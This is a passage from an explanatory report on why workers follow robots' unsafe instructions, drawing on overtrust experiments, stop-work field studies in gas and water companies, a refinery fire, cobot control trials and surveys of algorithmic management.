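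The robot had told participants that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. But they never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who believes an adviser is better at a task has good reason to switch when they disagree, but participants were wrong to believe this of the robot, which had given them no evidence for it.

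Participants tended to reverse the answers they were less confident in. In the university sample, those who reversed an answer had been 49% confident in it on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. After switching, they were still only 48% confident, so they deferred to the robot without being sure it was right. A technician does the same if she reaches into the conveyor while doubting the lock.

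Holbrook and colleagues found that people who rated the robot as intelligent reversed their answers more often, and conclude that trust in its competence at least partly explains this. The robot's form made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the online experiment, participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. An unsafe instruction on a cobot's screen could therefore be nearly as persuasive as one spoken by a humanoid.

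The experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show that people trust robots too much compared with colleagues. Charalambous and colleagues describe research by Dzindolet and colleagues that compared human aids with automated ones, though not with robots. People thought the automated aid was more reliable than a human one that gave the same information, and they relied on the automation more as the risk increased. In the experiments on AI supervisors, by contrast, people followed software less than they followed humans.

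The difference may again depend on whether the question is technical or moral. *Robots in the moral loop* compared a robot adviser with a human one on military dilemmas. It quotes participants who doubted that a computer could understand morality, and one who found the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. No participant with the robot adviser wrote that they followed it blindly, although few people would describe themselves that way.

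The drone task probably exaggerates how readily the technician would yield, because participants had nothing left to check once the symbol disappeared. She can walk over to the conveyor's disconnect switch and look. If regulators eventually accept electronic isolation that she can see only on a display, her situation will be closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

Bad advice can also affect people's decisions after the adviser is gone. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with the help of a biased AI system. They kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, and their error rate did not fall as they classified more images. The experiment involved no robot or physical danger, but a technician who has cleared dozens of jams on a robot's false assurances of safety might reach in to clear the next one without asking the robot.

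### Why some errors reduce trust and others don't

Everyone in the virtual warehouse saw the shelf fall. A false statement about a conveyor becomes visible only if the belt starts, which may not happen for months. Suppose that a crew clears 1,000 jams and that the conveyor is still live in ten of them. A robot that always says "de-energised" is right 99% of the time without checking anything. If the belt restarts during just one of the ten live jams, the crew sees one mistake in 1,000 and may reasonably conclude that the robot is 99.9% reliable. Yet it is wrong about every live conveyor. (These numbers are invented.)

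Workers need to know how often the robot recognises a live conveyor, but the crew's experience is almost useless for this because nearly all of it comes from dead conveyors, where the robot could hardly go wrong. An employer could test this by keeping everyone clear of a conveyor, energising it and recording what the robot says.

People can also follow a robot after seeing it make a mistake. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Georgia Tech in which 26 participants first interacted with a robot in an ordinary task. When the researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, all 26 chose to follow the robot, including the half who had seen it perform poorly earlier.

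This result need not contradict the collapse of trust in the virtual warehouse, because the two experiments measured different things. Glawe and colleagues asked for a rating straight after a failure, when the task was over. Robinette and colleagues put people in a situation where they had to act at once. People can think poorly of a robot and still follow it if they have little time and no better idea. They may also assume that nobody would have put a faulty guide in the building.

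Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which a robot pointed one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. Milgram's participants found it much easier to refuse when two other teachers did, so a robot that can persuade people to ignore a crowd may weaken one of the best protections on a factory floor, the example of co-workers who refuse. But an explanation may also help an expert spot a robot's mistake. If the robot says that a conveyor is safe because its controller reads "stopped", a trained technician should know that this doesn't prove the conveyor is isolated.

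The effect of mental load on trust is less consistent. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 54 people aged 18 to 31 built a block pyramid with a robot arm. They trusted the robot more when the task was more demanding. The paper also cites a missile-command game in which a heavy mental load reduced trust, and studies in which people under heavy load relied more on a system despite doubting its advice. A busy technician might therefore follow the robot whether or not the pressure makes her trust it.

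Before each of the robot's moves in the block experiment, participants could let it continue or take over. If they took over, they gave up any reward for that step. These rewards added up to at most a few yuan over the task, and participants lost everything they had earned in it if the pyramid collapsed. A technician under production pressure faces a similar choice, because fitting a lock always takes time but protects her hand only if the robot is wrong. In the decision rule from the first section, the time lost is part of D. An employer can lower D by keeping locks beside the conveyor and not counting the time against her.

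Expertise probably helps workers trust their doubts about an instruction more than it helps them have those doubts in the first place. Holbrook's participants held on to answers they were confident in, and they were less likely to abandon correct answers than wrong ones. Similarly, a technician who knows why a push button can't isolate a conveyor should be hard to talk out of asking for a lock. But the pilots knew their aircraft well and still overlooked the wrong mode. In the experiment with the virtual robot arm, reported trust did not differ significantly with years of factory or warehouse work, though most participants had only a few years.

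Researchers often study people without expertise, so it is uncertain how well expertise would protect workers from false statements. Cymek and colleagues excluded one participant because he regularly worked with electronic parts. Holbrook and colleagues call for similar experiments with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. Maintenance technicians would also be good participants.

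### Wrong maintenance advice from a language model

None of these experiments tested instructions written by a language model for maintenance work. Their robots moved objects, marked defects, pointed out routes or gave scripted opinions. A language model can also answer follow-up questions and give a reason for almost anything, including a mistake. The evacuation experiment suggests that a model's reasons would make people more compliant, and the circuit-board experiment suggests that a long run of correct answers would make them less alert. Both are inferences from other tasks. A technician who knows her machine may find a wrong answer easier to spot when the model explains its reasoning.

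One possible safeguard is to have the technician record her own observation before she sees the assistant's advice. For example, she could first have to answer "Is there a lock on the disconnect switch?" Holbrook and colleagues propose a period of deliberation before people see an AI's recommendation. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust in advice about healthy meals. The safeguard might work less well on a factory floor, where a technician who answers the same question 20 times a day could start tapping "yes" without looking.

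Researchers could test such an assistant on working technicians with the same kind of mock machine that would suit tests of AI supervisors, but they should mix correct instructions with dangerous ones. Otherwise a technician who rejects every instruction would look safe in the test, even though she might ignore a true warning on a real line.

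## Field studies of workers stopping unsafe work

A technician who doubts a robot's all-clear may not act on that doubt. Many employers give workers the authority to stop work in such cases, but field researchers disagree about how hard that authority is to use. Gas workers in focus groups said they feared how other people would react if they stopped a job, while repair crews at a water company stopped jobs constantly and treated it as routine. Much of the difference probably comes from the options the water crews had for jobs they didn't want to finish.

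### How a stop-work policy operates

IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, quotes company policies that describe four steps: "stop, notify, correct, and resume". The worker halts the job and tells a supervisor. Someone then investigates and removes the hazard before work starts again. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* advises investigating every stop to establish whether there was a hazard, so a worker doesn't have to be right about the hazard to stop the job.

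Policies set different thresholds for stopping work. One that IRMI quotes covers any "concerns or questions" about the control of a risk, which would include a technician's uncertainty about where the lock is. The American rule for offshore oil and gas is narrower. *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators to let all personnel stop work or decline a task, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental damage.

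They also differ over who can end a stop. Offshore, one person on the facility holds "ultimate work authority" and decides when the danger is over, and the operator must record that decision in writing. In its guide, the United Steelworkers union recommends that the job stay stopped until workers, union and management are all satisfied (USW, 2022). In both cases, people make the decision. If an employer let a robot declare the hazard resolved, the source of the disputed instruction would be making that decision.

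The offshore rule doesn't apply to factories or warehouses. USW points out that the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the main American workplace-safety law, does not include stop-work authority. The technician at the conveyor would therefore normally have that authority only if her employer or a union contract granted it.

### When the right to stop becomes a duty

Many policies give workers both the authority and an "obligation" to stop unsafe work. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, note that employers often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and can then use the policy to hold them accountable after an accident. According to ISHN's *Worker engagement requires enabling workers to speak up*, some organisations name the worker's "not stopping" as the root cause of an accident.

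A technician who loses fingers after following a robot's instructions could face the same accusation. Her employer could show the signed pledge, and perhaps a log showing that she never pressed the robot's stop button. She would then be blamed for trusting a robot that her employer had told her to use.

The threat of blame gives a worker little extra reason to stop, because she would be blamed only if she got hurt. Under the decision rule from the first section, if she puts the risk of injury at 1 in 1,000 and the cost of an injury at $500,000, the expected cost of reaching in is $500. If discipline after an accident would cost her another $20,000, that rises to only $520. A duty to stop may therefore protect the employer more than it changes what the worker does.

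### Focus groups in the gas industry

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They asked why people stop unsafe work, how they do it, and what makes it easier or harder. Their main conclusion was that willingness to stop is not enough, because the decision also depends on the circumstances around the worker.

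Havinga and colleagues summarise the individual factors that affected whether workers spoke up. These included whether a worker feared other people's response, whether they found her credible, and whether they agreed that the job was dangerous. Experience and job security also mattered, and a temporary worker could have more to lose by speaking up.

Support from management and their own team made it easier for workers to stop unsafe work. Written procedures and stop-work policies also helped, because workers could cite them as the reason for stopping instead of relying on their own judgement alone. The technician at the conveyor has an unusually good rule to cite, since the lockout standard requires exactly what she is asking for.

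These are workers' accounts of their decisions, given in front of colleagues. David Provan, one of the researchers, acknowledges on the podcast The Safety of Work (*How are stop work decisions made?*) that Weber's team never watched anyone stop a job. People in a group may be reluctant to admit carrying on with a dangerous job, and are more likely to remember an argument with a supervisor than a job they quietly put off until the next day. The focus groups are good evidence of what workers find difficult, but they can't show how often the difficulty arises.

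### Three months with a water company

Jop Havinga came across the subject by accident while spending three months at a water company studying how its safety management system affected everyday work. On the podcast, he recalls overhearing two fairly new operators discuss when to hand a job to someone else, and realising that the crews around him did this all the time.

The researcher rode in the trucks of six repair crews, ten operators in all. Each crew had an operator with plumbing training, and some also had an excavator driver. They fixed leaks and burst mains, often beside traffic, with water under pressure and sometimes with asbestos in the older pipes. A scheduling and dispatch office assigned the jobs and stayed in contact with them during their shifts.

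Havinga and colleagues counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual people. By that definition, a crew stopped at least one job on more than half of the days Havinga observed. Single operators handed over all or part of almost half of the jobs he observed, in several cases after only looking at the site. Two-person crews stopped less often, but still more than once a week on average.

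The crews' reasons were all about how best to do the job. They needed different tools or more people, the job would run past the end of the shift, or the repair would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Operators also mentioned fatigue in interviews. They did not think of these as safety decisions, although better tools and rested workers make a job safer.

#### Why procedures rarely stopped a job

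The crews had to complete a checklist before common hazardous activities and, in principle, cancel the job if they couldn't meet a requirement. All but one crew said at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible. Some ticked the impossible items anyway, some left them blank and some marked them with a cross. Crews also disagreed about what counted as "machinery" or who was an "authorised person", but they did the work in much the same way.

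The crews sensibly carried on, since the next crew would arrive with the same tools and find the same conditions. Stopping would delay the job without making it safer. The daily vehicle inspections had a similar problem. One operator said a two-person crew could need two hours to do them all thoroughly, and crews admitted they lacked the skill to judge some of the parts.

Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once. An operator discovered that the job was inside a rail corridor, where the company required a railway observer, and rang the dispatchers and his supervisor to ask for one. He knew the rule so well that he never opened the checklist. This requirement differed from the others because somebody could meet it with a bit of planning, which would actually make the next crew safer.

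#### What made stopping easy or hard

Operators said people listened to them. "Stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things," one said. They knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been disciplined. They also didn't have to justify a handover, because nobody expected the first crew to finish every job.

Other things pushed crews to continue. They felt more pressure when customers had no water, and they disliked leaving an open hole that someone could fall into. If a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free, they carried on. Some worried about making extra work for colleagues, especially at the most remote depot, where crews tended to hear what had happened to the jobs they passed on.

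The crews could stop work easily, but they were not good at reporting problems. Havinga and colleagues take the impossible checklist items as a sign that the crews weren't raising every issue. When the crews handed over a job, they focused more on telling the dispatchers what the next crew would need than on explaining what had gone wrong. Workers could likewise hand over every job that a robot gets wrong without their employer learning that the robot is unreliable.

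### Courage or routine

Training and stop-work policies often treat stopping work as difficult and requiring courage. The gas workers' accounts are largely consistent with this view, but the water crews' behavior is not. The table compares the two studies.

| | Weber and colleagues: gas industry | Havinga and colleagues: water company |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Workers' accounts in ten focus groups | Observation of six crews, plus interviews |
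| What counted as stopping | Stopping a task that workers considered unsafe | Any decision not to finish a job as assigned |
| Other people's reactions | Fear of them affected whether people spoke up | Others took concerns seriously |
| Credibility | Affected whether people spoke up | Crews did not have to convince anyone |
| Written rules | Gave workers a reason to cite | Rarely led to a stop |

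The second row accounts for much of the conflict. A crew that puts off a repair so that people can cook dinner has stopped work by Havinga's definition, but people in a focus group about safety would be unlikely to mention it. They probably described hard decisions rather than the many easy ones included in his count.

At the water company, dispatchers, supervisors and operators each had a recognised part in planning jobs. Havinga suggests on the podcast that this spread the tension between several people, whereas a worker who gets a job directly from one supervisor has to turn that supervisor down to refuse it. The crews he studied also had the best information about each site, since the dispatchers often had only a vague report from a member of the public.

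Havinga expects every organisation to have both easy and hard decisions about stopping work, and Provan gives the example of a pilot who makes a hard one by refusing to take off with 300 passengers on board. This seems right. Local supervisors arranged which crews Havinga visited, and six crews at one company can't show how common the hard decisions are elsewhere. Greenshields (2017), in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, interviewed six employees from safety-critical industries in Western Canada and likewise concluded that formal schemes work differently from how organisations describe them, though six interviews add only a little evidence.

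A worker who questions a robot's instruction while the line is stopped probably faces a hard decision. Her employer may be able to make it easy by giving her somewhere to send the job.

### How often workers intervene when they see a hazard

An intervention rate is the number of times workers act on a hazard divided by the number of times they notice one. Havinga's figures are different, because they divide stopped jobs by all jobs. Suppose that a crew does 100 jobs and hands over 45, mostly for want of the right tools. If the crew noticed a serious danger in ten of the 100 and stopped only two of those, it would have stopped 45% of its jobs but intervened in just 20% of the dangerous ones. (These numbers are invented.)

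Company records also leave out the hazards that workers noticed but ignored. IRMI describes a construction safety manager who credited a stop-work policy with improving his company's safety. About ten years after joining the company, he could not recall anyone ever stopping work under the policy. The sites may have been safe, or workers may have settled problems by talking to each other, as he believed. Workers may also have seen hazards and ignored them. A count of zero stops is compatible with all of these explanations.

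Experimenters avoid this problem by staging the emergency. IRMI cites an experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané in which 70% of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, compared with about 40% when others were present. In the simulated intubation described earlier, nearly two-thirds of the students challenged the senior doctor. Darley and Latané's result suggests that having more people around a hazard doesn't guarantee that one of them will act, but neither result predicts what a factory worker would do.

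A robot might have a similar effect. People who are unsure whether something is an emergency look at how others react, and a technician may assume that a robot with many sensors would have raised an alarm if the conveyor were dangerous. This is speculation, because Darley and Latané's experiment did not involve robots.

### When operators do not shut down in time

On September 20, 2022, a cloud of naphtha vapour caught fire at a BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two workers, who were brothers. Staff had deliberately released the naphtha, a flammable liquid, from a pressurised vessel to the ground while trying to deal with an abnormal situation. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the accident in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

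Conditions worsened throughout the day, and the control room received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire. The alarms overwhelmed the operators and led to delays and mistakes. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, nobody used stop-work authority or any other means to shut down the refinery, or switch it to a holding mode called hot circulation, soon enough to save the two men.

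It is unclear how much authority the operators thought they had. The CSB recommended that the refinery develop or revise a policy so that it "clearly" lets employees stop unsafe work (Messer, 2025, *Board Action Report*), which suggests that any earlier policy was unclear. The fire is therefore weak evidence that workers ignore a right to stop, and better evidence that people facing a flood of alarms struggle to recognise when to use it.

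A book on process safety from CCPS, a centre run by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a high-risk plant where written procedures let operators start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval (CCPS, 2018). Operators confirmed that they knew the procedures and had received the training. The plant still had an explosion that injured people.

CCPS presents the case as a failure by management to support stop-work authority, and says that investigations had undermined the shutdown process. The plant is anonymous, so outsiders can't check this account, but the mechanism is plausible. If managers respond to every shutdown by asking whether it was really necessary, the next operator will presumably hesitate. An investigation after a stop helps workers only if it focuses on the hazard rather than the person who stopped work.

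The Toledo refinery's new operator, Ohio Refining Company, has since written a stop-work procedure with input from union representatives. Messer reports that the company trained employees and contractors, handed out cards and posters, and will repeat the training every two years. The CSB accepted these measures in May 2025. They show that a policy now exists, but not whether operators would shut a unit down early during the next flood of alarms.

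A robot that gives dozens of minor warnings per shift could create a small alarm flood. A technician who is busy dismissing these warnings has less attention for important messages, including a false all-clear.

### Assertiveness training

Employers often respond to silence by training people to speak up. The best-known model is crew resource management, which airlines developed to improve how flight crews communicate and make decisions. Early programmes heavily emphasised assertiveness, for example by teaching co-pilots to challenge captains.

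Havinga and colleagues report that some programmes made people more willing to challenge superiors during training exercises, but reviews have not found that crew resource management as a whole improves safety, in aviation or elsewhere. They also cite research on assertiveness, which found that the listener, the group's climate and the organisation's policies matter as well as the speaker's skills.

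The reviews could have missed a real benefit from assertiveness training, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a factory averages two serious injuries a year, occurring independently. It would have one or none in about 41% of years by luck, so a single good year after a training course is weak evidence that the training worked. Researchers would need data from many factories or many years to detect even a large improvement. Still, employers who rely on the training have no proof that it works outside the classroom.

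Such training might help a worried technician speak up, but it usually prepares people to persuade another person, who can reconsider. If the robot just repeats its assurance, the technician is no safer for speaking up unless she also refuses to reach in.

### Stopping a robot's job

None of the workers in these studies took instructions from a robot, so applying the findings to the jammed conveyor is an inference. The water company example still suggests some practical differences between a robot that a technician can easily challenge and one she can't.

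#### Whether the robot accepts a stop

A robot could respond to an objection by repeating the instruction, recording a refusal or passing the job to someone else. Passing the job on is closest to what the dispatchers did. From a message such as "If you don't see a lock, press here and maintenance will take over", a worker can infer that the employer expects some jobs to change hands and that pressing the button is part of doing the job properly. "Task refused" sounds like the first step towards disciplining her.

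The robot should not demand a long explanation for a stop. Provan says having to explain a stop to a supervisor or call centre was a further barrier for the workers his team interviewed. Havinga adds that skilled workers often find it hard to say why something seems wrong. But if nobody explains anything, the robot's mistake may go uncorrected. To get around this, an employer could have the robot save its instruction and the conveyor's sensor readings whenever someone presses the button, and ask an engineer to examine the record later.

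#### Whether there is another way to clear the jam

Havinga and colleagues recommend giving workers another way to finish a job, for instance by describing one in the procedure or setting up a specialised team. On the podcast, Havinga gives the example of a team that deals only with asbestos, so crews who find it would know that the company wants them to hand the job over.

At the conveyor, the alternative could simply be a lock hanging beside the disconnect switch. Asking for it would be like asking for the railway observer, because someone can provide it and the job then becomes safer. If the only locks are in a cabinet at the other end of the building, and every shift clears jams without them, stopping may seem as pointless as cancelling a job over an impossible checklist item. An operator who isn't authorised to fit a lock also needs a colleague who is, and the night shift may not have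 one.

The decision rule shows how much this could matter. In the first section's example, with the risk of injury at 1 in 1,000, the technician objected as long as she put the chance of a reprisal below 2.4%, but the delay cost her only $20. If she has to wait an hour for a colleague and loses a $400 bonus, that limit falls to 0.5%. Once the delay costs her more than $500, she reaches in even if she has no fear of reprisal at all. (These figures are again invented.)

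#### Whether she can reach a person

The operator in the rail corridor phoned people who could change the plan. A robot that assigns the work, gives the instructions and records the delays would replace several of those people, and a technician who disputes its instruction might have nobody else to ask. The experiments on AI supervisors suggest that some workers could find it easier to refuse a robot than a human supervisor, but they would still need the robot to let them leave the job unfinished.

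A phone number for a maintenance lead would help only if someone answers it on every shift and has the authority to keep the conveyor stopped. If that person can only read the same controller status from another screen, the technician learns nothing new about whether the belt can move.

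## Workplaces where robots and software set the pace

The water company's crews could hand over a job because they decided when to leave a site. Many warehouse and factory workers have less control, because a machine brings them each item with instructions for handling it. This kind of work could make it harder for the technician at the conveyor to wait for a lock, and could leave her with no colleague nearby to ask. Surveys and case studies suggest that both problems occur, though much depends on how managers use the machines.

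### The OSH Pulse survey

EU-OSHA's OSH Pulse survey reached about 27,000 workers across the EU by telephone in spring 2022. Around 3% of them (roughly 800) said they used "robots that interact with you" in their main job. In *Human–robot interaction*, Riso and Adascalitei (2024) compared these robot users with the other workers.

The survey asked, "Would you say that the use of digital technologies in your workplace …?" and let people choose more than one ending. The table shows how much more often robot users chose each ending, after adjustments for age, gender, education, contract, occupation, sector and country.

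| Ending | Difference for robot users | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "determines the speed or pace of your work" | +11 percentage points | 1.64 |
| "increases surveillance of you at work" | +8.7 points | 1.42 |
| "reduces your autonomy at work" | +7 points | 1.34 |
| "increases your workload" | +5 points | 1.28 |
| "results in you working alone" | +5 points | 1.25 |

If half of the other workers said that technology determined their pace, an odds ratio of 1.64 would mean that about 62% of robot users said the same. All five differences are statistically significant, but the estimate for working alone is imprecise. Its standard error implies an odds ratio between about 1.05, which would be a negligible difference, and 1.48.

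Riso and Adascalitei describe the first result as a faster pace of work, but the survey question was only whether technology *determines* the pace, which a slow robot can also do. They mention a Finnish medical device factory where a cobot slowed the work down and frustrated workers, who had to wait for it.

The survey can't show that robots cause any of these conditions. Its questions were about digital technologies in general, so a robot user who reported more surveillance may have been thinking of a handheld scanner, and the analysis did not adjust for other devices. Employers may also install robots mainly in jobs that were already fast and closely monitored. Adjusting for occupation and sector would only partly correct for this, because the analysis used just three broad occupational groups and four sectors. Workers also answered the survey only once, so their answers can't show how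 their jobs changed after a robot arrived.

Other research on work intensity gives mixed results. Riso and Adascalitei cite a study of European data from 1995 to 2005 that found robots increased work intensity. They also cite a German survey of 2,032 firms that found no difference in intensity between workplaces with newer digital technology and those with traditional robots.

A newer survey, EU-OSHA's *OSH Pulse 2025* (2025), covers more recent technology but is less specific about robots. It polled more than 28,000 workers in March and April 2025. Of these, 48% said digital technologies determined the speed or pace of their work, and 30% said the technologies resulted in them working in isolation. EU-OSHA told a safety conference that one in four workers reported digital tools allocating their tasks or shifts, delivering instructions or supervising their performance. That figure would include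 workers whose app only assigns shifts, so the share who get instructions from a machine on how to do a task could be much smaller.

### Working alone

The difference in lone working is one of the smallest in the table, but it may matter most at the conveyor. A worker on her own has no colleagues to confirm her doubt or to refuse first. Support of this kind seems to have helped the nurses in the Valium experiment and some of Milgram's participants.

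Riso and Adascalitei also studied seven workplaces with robots, where researchers interviewed 61 people between December 2022 and April 2023. Two were warehouses in which robots carry shelves to workers, who stay at individual workstations and have little contact with each other. The French warehouse had reduced this isolation by arranging the space so that colleagues could talk and by letting them rotate between the robot workstation and other tasks.

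At an Italian hospital, pharmacy technicians who ran a drug-dispensing robot in a small, remote, windowless area reported a risk of isolation. A rotation system helped there too. But the technicians had to call the supplier's engineer for minor faults they could have fixed themselves, which caused delays and made them feel powerless. In a factory with the same arrangement, a worker who doubts the robot might have only the supplier to ask, and the supplier may know little about the conveyor.

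Workers may also have little contact with the next shift. At a Lithuanian factory, operators had so little time to talk at shift changes that the production line was delayed. If a technician there noticed a robot wrongly signal that it was safe to proceed at the end of her shift, the next operator might never hear about it.

These accounts probably understate the problems. Riso and Adascalitei acknowledge that the participating companies were keen to share positive experiences, that managers may have chosen which workers were interviewed, and that interviewees approved the individual reports before publication.

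### Taking instructions in a robotic warehouse

The two warehouses are among the closest existing cases to a robot that directs people. The system tells workers which items to pick, move or store and how to do it, and a camera-based system shows them where to put things. Managers can adjust how the main system divides the work. But workers have to fit in with the robots' movements, which are barely adjusted for individual needs.

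A worker in such a job spends the day following harmless instructions, which is most of what her employer pays her to do. She has little reason to assess each one, so she could follow an unsafe instruction just as automatically. None of the interviews tested this, but it would be consistent with the circuit-board experiment, in which people missed a robot's errors after a long run of correct results.

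The warehouse workers did not say the robots put much pressure on them. They reported a steady pace and said that handling more orders had not made the work more stressful. Those in Italy thought that if people did the robots' work, they would rush to outdo each other. No more than five shelves can queue at a workstation, so a worker who stops for ten minutes returns to at most five waiting shelves. In the decision rule from the first section, a limit like this could reduce D, the burden a delay puts on the worker, although the customers' orders would still be late.

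Pressure was higher at the Lithuanian factory, where automation had led to higher production goals. Workers there reported a faster pace and tight deadlines, though they saw this as a challenge and did not necessarily mind. At the Italian hospital, staff said that the robot saved time but that managers had filled that time with other tasks, some of them harder.

Riso and Adascalitei conclude from the case studies that the harm comes from management choices rather than the technology itself. This fits what the workers said, but the technology makes some of those choices much easier. Both warehouse systems record how many orders and items people process. The companies said they used such data to monitor teams, not individuals, though they could do either. If a manager changed that policy, a technician who spent 20 minutes waiting for a lock would show up in the data as a slow worker. Unless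 the system also recorded why she stopped, she would have to explain the delay.

Robots can also interrupt people who are busy elsewhere. When cleaning robots at a Spanish hospital get stuck, they send an alert to a worker's phone, and she has to leave what she is doing to free them. The jammed conveyor is similar because a machine calls a person over to fix a problem it can't solve. A worker with other tasks waiting may want to clear the jam quickly and get back to them.

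However, automation could make it easier to reach a human supervisor. In the Italian warehouse, the system took over enough of the line managers' work that they spent more time talking with the operators. Some of these conversations were about productivity, so whether a worker would use one to question an instruction probably depends on the manager.

### Operators who control their own cobot

Letting workers control the machine is an obvious remedy for machine pacing. Wolffgramm and colleagues (2025), in *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, tested this with 40 Dutch students, most of them on technical courses. Each student assembled five keyboards by hand and then five more with a cobot, which could fetch the keyboards, scan barcodes, collect each keyboard's 40 keys and inspect the result. A researcher played the foreman and asked for an error-free keyboard within seven and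 a half minutes.

The researchers gave three groups of students different amounts of control, or "job decision latitude". They also programmed the cobot to collect some faulty keys and checked three times whether each student noticed. Students passed if they left the faulty keys alone in at least two of the three checks.

| What students could change | Students in group | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the cobot | 15 | 6 of 15 |
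| Also change its speed and take over its tasks | 13 | 4 of 11 |
| Also edit its program | 12 | 8 of 11 |

(The researchers could assess only 11 students in each of the last two groups.)

Of the 37 students, 19 failed, even though the errors were in front of them. Being able to pause the cobot did not solve the problem, because a student who thinks the keys are correct has no reason to stop. Only three of the 15 students in the first group used the pause, and ten said it gave them too little control.

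Students with more control mostly used it to work faster. In the second group, 12 of 13 sped up the cobot, and some then struggled to keep up with the pace they had set. In the third group, six students said they did not change the program because they felt short of time. The students had no job to lose and received a €15 gift card for taking part. A deadline and a foreman were apparently enough to create production pressure without any threat of discipline.

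Wolffgramm and colleagues attribute the first group's failures to a slow and seemingly flawless cobot, which let students' attention wander. They attribute the second group's failures to a fast cobot, which kept students too busy. Both explanations are plausible, but the two groups did about equally badly, so slowing the robot down would not necessarily make people more alert.

The third group's better result is encouraging, but with so few students the difference from the second group could easily be due to chance. Students who looked into the program may have paid more attention to the cobot, but some had deleted the step that collected the faulty keys, which could also explain the result because the cobot no longer made the mistake.

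Deleting the faulty conveyor step would be better than quietly working around it, because it would also protect the next shift. But two students who edited the program without help introduced new faults, including missing keys and unexpected stops. A similar mistake in a safety instruction could injure someone. OSHwiki, EU-OSHA's online reference work, advises employers to agree clearly on who may program a cobot. A sensible compromise would let any worker suspend an instruction but leave the correction to someone trained to make it.

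Operators in real factories seem to have less control than the third group. *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 36 managers and operators at 15 small and medium-sized Dutch manufacturers. The cobots worked as "autonomous and rigid mini-robots" that handled one or a few products in large quantities. Operators found their jobs more motivating than before, but the cobots' steady operation also led to out-of-the-loop problems, in which people lose track of what a machine is doing and are slower to notice when it fails.

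Giving workers control may still be worthwhile for other reasons. *Designing tasks in human-robot interaction* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment with 112 people on an assembly line with two lightweight robots. Participants experienced the work more positively when they had a combination of control over timing, methods and decisions. But this finding is about how the work felt, and people who have control don't always use it to check the machine, as the example of the Dutch students shows.

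Some workers can avoid a robot altogether. Analysts at a Swedish hospital laboratory, one of Riso and Adascalitei's seven cases, chose whether to use its cobots. In a Swedish restaurant, experienced waiting staff were reluctant to use a serving robot that they considered a gimmick, and preferred to deal with customers themselves. They risked little by resisting because the robot was optional. A warehouse worker who rejects the system's instructions has no other way to do her job.

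### Speaking up at a delivery company

Delivery platforms rely heavily on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. *Will Employees Still Speak up Under Algorithmic Management?* (2026) examined its effect on how often employees raise suggestions and concerns to improve their work. The researchers surveyed 351 employees of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, including couriers and station staff, in three rounds two weeks apart. In the first round, employees described how the software managed them, and in the second, how far they felt personally responsible for improving things at work. Supervisors then rated how often each employee spoke up.

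The study distinguishes four functions of the software. The table shows how strongly each correlated with employees' sense of responsibility. A value of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Function | Meaning | Correlation with felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Prescribes how to do the work | −0.68 |
| Scheduling | Sets the order, timing and pace, including breaks | −0.61 |
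| Monitoring | Tracks and evaluates behavior | −0.56 |
| Feedback | Tells employees about their results | +0.37 |

Employees who felt more responsible also spoke up more, according to their supervisors (a correlation of 0.44). The study suggests that people who take detailed instructions from software come to see improvement as somebody else's job. These effects were stronger among employees who believed that outside forces mostly determine what happens to them at work.

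This reason for silence differs from fear and overtrust. A technician might notice that the lock is missing, doubt the robot and expect no punishment, but still assume that the system and the people who run it are responsible for the condition of the conveyor. Telling her that checking the robot is part of her job might change that assumption, but reassuring her that she won't get into trouble would not.

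This result can be reconciled with the scenario studies in which people said they would speak up more readily to an algorithm than to a human manager. Those studies compared algorithms with humans, whereas the Meituan study compared people who all worked with the algorithm but felt directed by it to different degrees. People could find software easier to criticise than a human manager and still criticise it less as it takes over more decisions.

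These figures warrant caution. Employees were not randomly assigned to different kinds of management, so people who already felt little responsibility may have been more inclined to describe the software as controlling. Station managers handed out and collected the questionnaires, which might have discouraged frank answers. And 31 of the 351 employees reported having a doctorate, about twice as many as reported a master's degree. That would be very unusual at delivery stations, so it seems likely that some employees answered carelessly.

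The study also measured suggestions rather than refusals. For example, supervisors answered whether the employee makes recommendations about issues that affect the work group. An employee might do this often at morning meetings and still follow an unsafe instruction when she is behind schedule.

The finding on feedback concerns information that the software gives employees about their own performance, so it can't show whether people speak up more when somebody answers their suggestions. They probably would, since a worker who reports a false all-clear and hears nothing back may not bother to report the next one, but that would need a separate test.

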